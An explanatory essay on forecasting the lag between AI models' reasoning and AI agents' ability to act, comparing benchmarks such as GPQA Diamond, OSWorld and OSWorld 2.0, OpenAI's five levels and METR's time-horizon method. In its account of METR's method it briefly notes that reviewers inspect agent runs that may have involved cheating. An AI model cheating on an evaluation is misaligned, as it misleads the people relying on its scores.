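# Forecasting when AI agents will act as well as AI models reason

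## What reasoning and acting mean for an AI system

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. In late 2026, the best models match or beat human experts on many fully specified problems, but agents built on them are much less dependable at long jobs that nobody has spelled out. Much office work consists of such jobs, so when agents catch up matters to anyone planning around AI.

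GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four accounting certification exams in 2023. But when *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much stronger models on ordinary bookkeeping tasks, none completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts. That standard is strict, though not an odd one for bookkeeping.

### From continuing a text to reasoning at length

A language model continues text by calculating how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, which developers set in stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples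 and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. Post-training then adapts the model for use. One method, reinforcement learning, rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, which shifts the weights toward producing whatever earns reward.

For about a decade, better models came mostly from bigger training runs. Chatbots of that period began their replies at once, with no room to try an idea and drop it. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes a long "chain of thought", or intermediate working, before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make that working productive. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. Developers could now get better answers from a trained model by using more computation when it answered.

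The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground. A model that replied immediately answered "a sugar cube", then stretched the meaning of each line to fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and chose coffee beans.

Reasoning models spread quickly in 2025. For mathematics and code, developers could automatically reward a model when its output passed a check, such as matching the correct number or running correctly as a program. They could also copy some of the skill by distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. The models' chains of thought still sometimes wander or repeat themselves. The gains were largest on problems that are complete as stated and that a model can answer without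 acting on anything outside the conversation. *Reasoning capability* here means how well a model solves such problems.

### From a model to an agent

A model produces text, so writing "pay the supplier $5,700" does not make the payment. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for taking actions. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies in an agreed text format, naming a tool and giving details such as which file to open. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the model produces its next request. The run ends when the model makes no further request or reaches a limit. Benchek and colleagues allowed 500 steps and 5 million tokens per task.

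The word "agent" mostly refers to that loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. An invoice workflow, for example, might always read the total, then compare it with the order, then flag any difference. An agent chooses its own next step. This is useful when nobody can predict the steps, but it also makes an early mistake more likely to spoil the rest of the task.

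Many engineers call the scaffold a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes them, using "harness" for the loop itself. In its broad sense, "scaffold" covers both of the things Hugging Face distinguishes.

The scaffold also controls what information the model sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job may exceed that limit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, points out that a scaffold can keep a long job going within a small window by summarizing along the way, and that a system with a very large window may still keep nothing between sessions. In the computer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent has to keep track of constraints, evidence, earlier decisions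 and remaining checks over hundreds of steps.

All this means that an agent's performance belongs to a whole arrangement and not to the model alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it operates and U the user or institution that delegates the work. A change in any of these can change the result. Anthropic's engineers ran into a small example while building a coding agent. Their tools accepted file addresses relative to the current folder, and the model made mistakes once the agent had moved to a different folder. The engineers altered the tool so that it required full addresses, and the mistakes stopped. Nobody had touched the model.

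*Agentic capability* is how well an AI system pursues a goal through many actions, using tools, in an environment that responds and changes. It can improve between model releases when someone improves the scaffold. It also depends on reasoning, which Zhu and Cai regard as necessary but not sufficient for action. The definitions of reasoning and agentic capability classify tasks and do not imply that the model has two separate faculties. An agent may fail at a task because of a simple reasoning error.

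### One invoice, as a question and as a job

Suppose a company orders 40 chairs at $150 each. Warehouse staff sign for 38. The supplier sends an invoice for all 40, totaling $6,000. How much should the company pay now?

It should pay for what arrived, 38 × $150 = $5,700, and query the other $300. Current models can easily work this out. But whoever wrote the question had already done much of the work by picking out the right order, leaving out every irrelevant document and vouching for the figures.

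In a job, a manager might give an agent the same task in one line: "Please reconcile the chair invoice before we close the month." Reconciling means comparing two records, identifying the differences, and explaining or correcting them. The manager's message doesn't include a price or a quantity.

The agent has to find the documents it needs. The invoice is in an inbox, the order in a purchasing system and the delivery note in a shared folder, possibly beside another order from the same supplier. Benchek and colleagues built their accounting tasks in a similar way. Each task needs 7.5 files on average, the prompts seldom name them, and the researchers deliberately put contradictions among the documents.

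An agent also has to operate software. To record a bill, it must enter the bill in the accounting program under the correct supplier, account and month. A mistake in any of these makes the books wrong, even if the sum is right.

Halfway through the task, the warehouse corrects its record because the last two chairs turned up that morning. The amount due is now $6,000, so an agent still using $5,700 is wrong even though it miscalculated nothing. The agent then posts the corrected bill, but the accounting program's reply doesn't make clear whether the bill went through. Posting it again could pay the supplier twice, and moving on could leave the supplier unpaid, so the agent needs to check the ledger before doing either. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of problem in office and household tasks. In some runs, each agent received a correction partway through.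 In others, it received an ambiguous reply to an operation that had succeeded in one hidden version of the task and failed in the other.

Some of the facts an agent needs aren't written in any file. For example, someone in purchasing knows whether the company pays part of an invoice or holds the whole sum until the order is complete. The agent has to judge when to ask, because it will guess if it never asks and won't save anyone time if it asks about everything.

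Last, the agent has to recognize when the job is done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The chair invoice is finished when the ledger holds one bill, for the right amount, in the right month, with the difference explained. The *checking cost* is the time and money a person spends to confirm this.

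A human clerk also has the advantage of experience, and after a year of these invoices knows that this supplier always ships in two lots. *Continual learning* means getting better at a job by doing it and keeping what one learned. In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), some of the experts interviewed doubted that AI could automate most mental work without continual learning. A scaffold can save notes between jobs, but even good notes are a limited substitute for a year's experience.

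### Clean tasks, messy tasks and benchmarks

The chair question is a *clean* task, meaning that it is self-contained and a computer can check the answer. The job is *messy* because it involves missing context, other people, changing conditions or results that need judgment. A task can require many actions and still be clean, such as when a programmer gives an agent a known bug to fix and a set of automatic tests.

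This matters for forecasting because clean tasks are easier to turn into tests. Zhu and Cai point out that the best-known measure of agents, the time horizon, is based on comparatively clean tasks. The time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. A forecaster who measures agents only on clean work will probably find a shorter lag than an employer would.

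A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It becomes *saturated* when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them, even if one has improved far more than another. OpenAI reported in 2024 that MATH and GSM8K, two widely used sets of mathematics problems, were already saturated. Anthropic adds that scores are misleading even before saturation, because only the hardest tasks remain and a large improvement raises the score only slightly.

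Systems can also do better in tests before release than in actual use, which the safety report calls an "evaluation gap". A stricter test for whole jobs is whether the work meets the *human standard*, meaning that a client or employer would accept it from a person. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which an agent's finished work meets this standard.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI ranked reasoning and acting on a five-level scale before it had achieved either. It showed the scale to its staff in July 2024, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported. The descriptions below follow the wording in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). The invoice column is an illustration.

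| Level | Description in 2024 | With the chair invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Explains what an invoice is |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Answers the question |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Does the job |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Helps devise a better way to catch billing errors |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Runs the company that bought the chairs |

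In Bloomberg's more specific account of the middle of the scale, a reasoner would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools, and an agent could spend several days taking actions for a user. OpenAI's executives placed their own systems at level 1, close to level 2.

Two months later, with o1 out in preview, chief executive Sam Altman used the order of the levels to make something like a forecast. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), he told an audience that getting from level one to level two "took a while", but that level two "enables level three relatively quickly". He did not give a date or a test for this forecast.

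The scale drew criticism from the start. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that it didn't mention artificial general intelligence, the company's stated goal. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" would prove as hard to define as general intelligence itself. Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy because a strong model may have no permission to act while a weak one has broad credentials. AI has also not reached the levels strictly in order. *The Horizon Gap* observes that models now solve problems that would have counted as research contributions a few years ago, which seems closer to level 4, while reliable work over many steps (level 3) remains unfinished. These objections still allow a looser claim, that dependable action comes after strong reasoning and that AI able to do an organization's work comes later than both.

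### What a forecast has to contain

A usable forecast has to put a number on Altman's "relatively quickly." If R is the date on which models reach a given human level in reasoning, and A is the date on which agents reach the corresponding level in autonomous action, *the lag* is A − R. A forecaster can measure the lag once both dates have passed, but until agents reach the level, only a minimum is known. For example, if models had reached some level in January 2025 and agents had still not matched it by December 2026, the lag would be at least 23 months, and that minimum would keep growing until agents reached the level.

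*The Horizon Gap* measures a gap in ability, which is how far a model's performance on a single step exceeds what a full system can reliably complete over a long series of steps. This differs from a lag in time, which could turn out to be short even if the gap is wide today, if agents are improving fast.

To estimate when the lag will end, a forecaster needs to know its cause as well as its present size. If agents fall short mainly because their scaffolds are clumsy, better software might close the lag in months. If they fall short because messy work is hard to score, progress on clean tasks could continue for years without carrying over to the rest. AISI notes that researchers can more easily produce a training signal where answers are straightforward to check. Two forecasters who agree on every past score can therefore still disagree by a decade about A because they disagree about the cause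 of the lag.

A forecast about firms must also include d, the delay between capable agents arriving and companies changing, which puts the change at A + d. AISI warns that systems able to automate most mental work may exist for a considerable time before automation becomes widespread. Even an agent that handles the chair invoice perfectly needs a login to the accounting system, and someone at the company has to decide whether to give it one.

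## Choosing two tests and dating the lag between them

The simplest way to measure the lag is to choose two tests that people have also taken, one of reasoning and one of acting. The lag is the time from when AI first beat the human score on the reasoning test to when it first did so on the acting test. Choosing the tests is harder than calculating the lag, and a different choice can change the result from a year and a half to a lag that hasn't ended yet.

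### Science questions and desktop chores

GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions from late 2023. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, says that specialists tried one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry was hard for physicists. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to take the test for its announcement of o1 in September 2024. They averaged about 70%, and o1 scored about 77%. A preview version of o1 came out that month, and Epoch AI dates the full model to December 17.

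The test for acting is *OSWorld*, which has 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, using ordinary programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Walker, in *OSWorld 2026*, gives the human score as 72.4%. The people tested were computer science students new to the software.

AI had passed that score by early April 2026. R&D World (2026) lists 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, and DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* places that model's restricted rollout in early April. Since 85.4% is 13 points above the human score, some earlier model probably crossed the line first. April 2026 is therefore the latest possible date for A, and the lag has a ceiling:

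A − R ≤ April 2026 − September 2024 = 19 months

Counting from the full release of o1 in December 2024 gives a lag of at most 16 months. With either starting date, AI took at most 19 months to go from beating people with doctorates at science questions to beating students at two-minute desktop chores. These tasks are so different that the lag seems less like a measurement of one thing.

### One model at one moment

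Another approach is to fix the date and compare a single model's scores on different tests. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. On OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task. The tests themselves don't support the conclusion that reasoning is nearly finished and acting is about three-quarters of the way there.

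ARC-AGI-3 arguably belongs on the acting side. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and goal of each game by making moves and watching what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measures how efficiently people use their moves, and Astra beat that human baseline on 96% of levels. So a model had already matched people at acting in small, self-contained worlds.

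OSWorld 2.0 is closer to office work. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim, which requires reading the reimbursement policy, finding the right amounts among receipts and bank charges, and recovering employee details from an old report. A new email changes the claim partway through, and because the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user a question before submitting. To make such tasks repeatable, OSWorld 2.0 uses custom-built copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and a simulated user who answers questions from a fixed set of facts.

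Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which a program (or sometimes a model) checks against the final state of the computer. As Epoch AI explains, the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints an agent satisfies, and binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks on which it satisfies all of them. If the expense claim had 27 equal checkpoints and an agent satisfied 20, its partial score would be 74%, but its binary score would be zero and the employee would not be reimbursed.

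*OSWorld 2.0* reported in June 2026 that the best agent it tested, running Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Astra's 72.6% is also a partial score, and it covers only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI's launch table doesn't give the share of tasks that Astra completed. According to the tracking site Steel.dev, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released two days before Astra, had a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of the tasks, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading.

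Astra's 72.6% is close to the 72.4% human score on the original OSWorld only by coincidence. The human score is the share of short tasks that people completed, while Astra's is the share of checkpoints it satisfied on long tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has no human success rate. Two annotators worked through every task and recorded how long it took, which shows that a person can do the tasks but not how often a skilled person would get every checkpoint right. Astra's 40 minutes isn't directly comparable with the human time of 1.6 hours, because it comes from a simulation of response times on the offline tasks and includes work that the agent didn't finish.

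A forecaster who wants to use OSWorld 2.0 anyway has to set their own pass mark. Fully completing half the tasks seems a lenient standard for a skilled worker. No entry on Steel.dev's tracker had met that standard by late November 2026, although the site had no results for the newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Reasoning date | Acting date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| o1 announced, September 2024 | Human score on OSWorld, April 2026 at the latest | At most 19 months |
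| Full o1 released, December 2024 | Human score on OSWorld, April 2026 at the latest | At most 16 months |
| o1 announced, September 2024 | Half of OSWorld 2.0 finished outright, no result by late November 2026 | Over 26 months, unless a newer model has passed |

### Same field or different fields

The 19-month lag may come partly from the step from reasoning to acting and partly from the tests' different subjects. GPQA Diamond covers science and OSWorld covers office tasks, and developers may have cared more about science questions than office tasks in 2024.

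Comparing two tests from the same field is cleaner. OpenAI's launch table includes Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 22.4% on it and 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Astra scored 64.6% and 96.0%. The agent score nearly tripled from one model to the next, while the reasoning score barely moved because it was already near its ceiling. The table gives no human score for Terminal-Bench Science, so this pair shows the gap closing but can't be used to date the lag.

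The best model also differs by field. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which lets researchers compare models from periods too far apart for any single test to cover. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

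Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first overall with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record in mathematics with 170, but Fable 5.1 led in software with 167 to Astra's 164. This fits a longer pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude had done better on software than their overall scores would predict. Claude's shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for two recent models.

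A forecaster who measures reasoning by mathematics and acting by software would see a wide gap in OpenAI's best model and little or none in Anthropic's. Part of any measured lag probably reflects what each company chose to train for.

Epoch rescales each field's index to match the general one, which removes the difference in pace that the forecaster wants to measure. The lag therefore can't be found by comparing when the best mathematics score and the best software score each reached, say, 160. Scores from different months can't safely be combined either. By October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, two points above Lee's figure.

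### Which people, which attempt and at what price

The human score depends on who took the test. A physicist would do much worse than a chemist on GPQA's chemistry questions, so with that physicist as the standard, AI would have passed GPQA earlier. On OSWorld, experienced office workers would presumably beat students who had never opened the programs, so with those workers as the standard, AI would have passed later. Both changes would lengthen the lag, which is a reason to think 19 months is low for a comparison of experts with experts, even though it is an upper limit for the scores actually used.

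Developers also differ in which attempt they report. OpenAI gave Astra's highest score at any effort setting. For OSWorld 2.0, Google reported the best of three runs of Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic averaged the first attempts from five runs of Claude Opus 5. This choice can change the score a lot. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is the right one if somebody can easily pick out the good attempt, but not for the chair invoice, where the agent may already have paid the supplier on its first wrong attempt.

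Then there is money. In the June tests, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task on OSWorld 2.0 and GPT-5.5 about $26, for binary scores of 20.6% and 13.0%. Dividing cost by success rate gives what each finished task really cost:

- Opus 4.8: $72.40 ÷ 0.206 ≈ $351
- GPT-5.5: $25.50 ÷ 0.130 ≈ $196

At an assumed wage of $45 an hour, 1.6 hours of a person's time costs $72. An employer with that budget would have had no use for either agent in June. But prices change quickly. Steel.dev lists a later agent from the company Simular that finished 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task. That is less than the $72 wage cost, before adding the cost of checking. A forecaster who sets a price limit will date A by when an agent succeeds within that limit, which may be months after one first succeeds at a higher price.

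Even within one test, task length changes the result. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. They completed none of the tasks that take a person more than about 2 hours 43 minutes.

### How the method goes wrong

The human scores on these tests measure different things. GPQA Diamond's is the percentage of questions that specialists got right, and OSWorld's is the percentage of tasks that students completed. ARC-AGI-3 has a baseline for the number of moves people need, and OSWorld 2.0 has human times but no human success rate. For FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other models, so we can tell from a score of 98% that a model has solved nearly all the problems, but not whether or when it passed a group of mathematicians.

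The scores companies report for their own models hold up fairly well on computer use, though self-grading is a natural worry for the GPQA comparison, where OpenAI tested both the people and the model. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the test, got 62.7%. Anthropic reported 70.6% for Opus 5, and Snorkel got 68.3%. For Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, R&D World cites 85.0% from Anthropic's documentation, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, lists 86.0%.

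Differences in set-up matter far more. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with its own neutral scaffold. The 99.9% score came from OpenAI's scaffold, which keeps the model's reasoning from one call to the next. The foundation attributes the 37-point gap to this handling of context, not to the model itself. OpenAI says its settings better match real use and don't specifically target the test, which is a fair defense if customers get the same scaffold. Anyone dating A from ARC-AGI-3 has to decide which score to use.

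An outside tester can report a higher score than a model's developer does. OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, measured 69% for the same model on its own version of the test. The difference is large enough that the two versions are best treated as separate tests.

Some tests are also partly broken. XLANG Lab, which made OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems when it produced the Verified version, including ambiguous instructions, websites that had changed and faulty grading. The human score of 72.4% comes from the original version, where people may have failed some ambiguous tasks without doing anything wrong. Mythos Preview's 85.4% comes from the repaired version, so the comparison somewhat favors AI and may put the crossing too early. Other benchmarks have flaws too. Mantell and Stewart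 report that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed, but couldn't get enough information to judge the other four.

Even if the scores were perfect, a passed test would show only that AI can do tasks like the ones in the test. Burnham says a high score on GPQA means that a model can answer self-contained graduate-level questions, and that how much this helps a working scientist is a separate matter. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says that if he had heard in 2020 that AI would handle questions like these, he would have predicted much bigger economic effects than the world saw when models were scoring around 50%. Burnham replies that the huge investment in AI since then suggests the tests did measure something important. Both can be right, but Adamczewski's experience is more useful to a forecaster because the error he describes is about timing.

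OSWorld has the same problem on the acting side. According to Epoch AI's review, a near-perfect score means that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, well above the students, when it completed only 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0. The newer test uses the same kind of computer and the same kind of work, but its tasks are longer and have more to keep track of. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard for an employee.

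### What remains uneven in Fable 5.2

Some weaknesses have no score because nobody has written a test for them. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which was released to the public on November 9, 2026. By the usual measures it was the strongest model yet. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had set an ECI record of 174.

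In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers whether Fable 5.2 counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines for this purpose as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He concludes that the model "almost" qualifies. He calls it "Jagged AGI" because it is often at expert level but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He writes that simple mistakes and made-up facts are no longer the main problem, which makes the remaining gaps harder to describe.

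For example, Mollick asked Fable to recreate, in a fun way, a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The model researched the course and built a website covering 35 major works. Neither Mollick nor the other AI models he used for checking found a major error. But the first version was joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems in very confident terms without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them itself.

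Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste, its ability or his own instructions. The distinction doesn't matter much for dating A, because in all three cases a person had to notice that accurate work was no good. He also had Fable plan a small business, but stopped before it could try to run one.

This is one person's account of tasks he picked himself, and no human expert attempted the same work for comparison, so it can't supply a date. It does fit with the findings of OSWorld 2.0, which sorted its agents' activity by type. Those agents ran on older models, and each spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

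## Measuring the lag in human working time

Percentage scores on different tests have no common unit, but the time humans need to do the tasks can supply one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to measure an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete at a stated rate, usually 50%. If agents have a horizon of 100 minutes in one field and two minutes in another, a forecaster who knows how fast horizons grow can convert that fifty-fold ratio into months of lag.

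### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current version uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions (for example, to write a certain function) and a program that scores the result.

METR starts by timing skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They lack the background knowledge that a regular employee would have, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

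Several people usually attempt each task, and METR averages the successful times using the geometric mean. If one tester succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, testers earned extra for speed or success, and they failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human time for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

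Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs the resulting agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. The scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure, and human reviewers look at any run that may have involved cheating. The agent's own speed doesn't affect its horizon. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need much less than two hours.

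METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

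To read off a horizon, METR chooses p and solves for t. At 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.386. So the two horizons are

log₂(t₅₀) = α / β

log₂(t₈₀) = (α − 1.386) / β

For example, METR first put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a model from 2025, at 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the model's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve. The longer horizon is 5.48 times the shorter one, or 2.45 doublings, so β = 1.386 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 0.565. Since log₂(137) is about 7.10, α = 0.565 × 7.10 ≈ 4.01. Putting other task lengths into the formula gives the rest of the table.

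| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The top row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and depend heavily on a few broken ones. Still, the horizon clearly shrinks as the required reliability rises. GPT-5's horizon is two hours for an employer who can throw away half the attempts, but would be measured in seconds for one who needs 99% reliability.

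The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying is unlikely to help on the tasks it always failed, so a second attempt adds less than it would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. In that case, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time.

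### A doubling every four to seven months

METR's first results covered models from 2019 to 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of just under an hour. The *doubling time*, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, was about seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In the new estimates, the doubling time depended much more on the year from which the trend was measured.

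| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 95% interval is 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure and 162 to 223 days for the original long-run figure. METR gave no interval for the figures since 2024, which cover the shortest period. The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

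Progress since 2023 looks faster on the new tasks because older models scored lower on them and newer ones higher. The time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. The change in METR's test alone added more than an hour to GPT-5's estimate.

Later readings were higher and less precise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and that figure lies just inside the interval for the earlier model. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above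 16 hours were unreliable.

Uncertainty in the human times affects the estimated growth rate less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the doubling time.

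METR's newest measurement, from November 20, 2026, is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the series. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

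### Turning a ratio into months

Let H₁ be the horizon in the leading field and H₂ the horizon in the trailing field on the same date, and suppose both double every D days. After t days the trailing horizon will be H₂ × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to H₁ and solving for t gives the time the trailing field needs to reach the leader's present level:

lag = D × log₂(H₁ / H₂)

In 2025, METR extended its measure beyond its own software tasks to other fields, including mathematics and science questions, computer use and driving. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single ratio will work for "acting" in general.

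Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate for computer use. In spring 2025 the best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks in OSWorld, and the median task took a person about 112 seconds. This suggests a 50% horizon of a little under two minutes. At about the same time, METR put the horizon on software tasks at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The software horizon was therefore between 32 and 65 times as long as the computer-use horizon, or roughly 50 times. The estimate is rough because an average score over tasks of mixed lengths isn't the same as a point on a fitted curve.

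| Ratio of horizons | Doublings | Lag at 131 days | Lag at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 14 months | 21 months |
| 32 | 5.0 | 22 months | 32 months |
| 50 | 5.6 | 24 months | 36 months |
| 65 | 6.0 | 26 months | 39 months |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio, doubling the ratio adds only one doubling time to the lag. If one horizon is wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, the lag changes by about five months at 131 days per doubling. An error that affects both fields equally cancels out. The choice of doubling time matters more, since going from 131 to 196 days adds a year to the lag for a fifty-fold ratio.

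GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on METR's software tasks. More than two years later, agents still completed fewer than half of OSWorld's two-minute tasks. Computer use therefore trailed software by over two years on tasks of about this length, so a lag of 24 months looks slightly low and 36 months remains possible.

A harder problem is that the formula treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the difficulty of a task for AI rise unevenly with human time instead of in a straight line. On all 12 measures they tried, their curves predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method did. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold jump.

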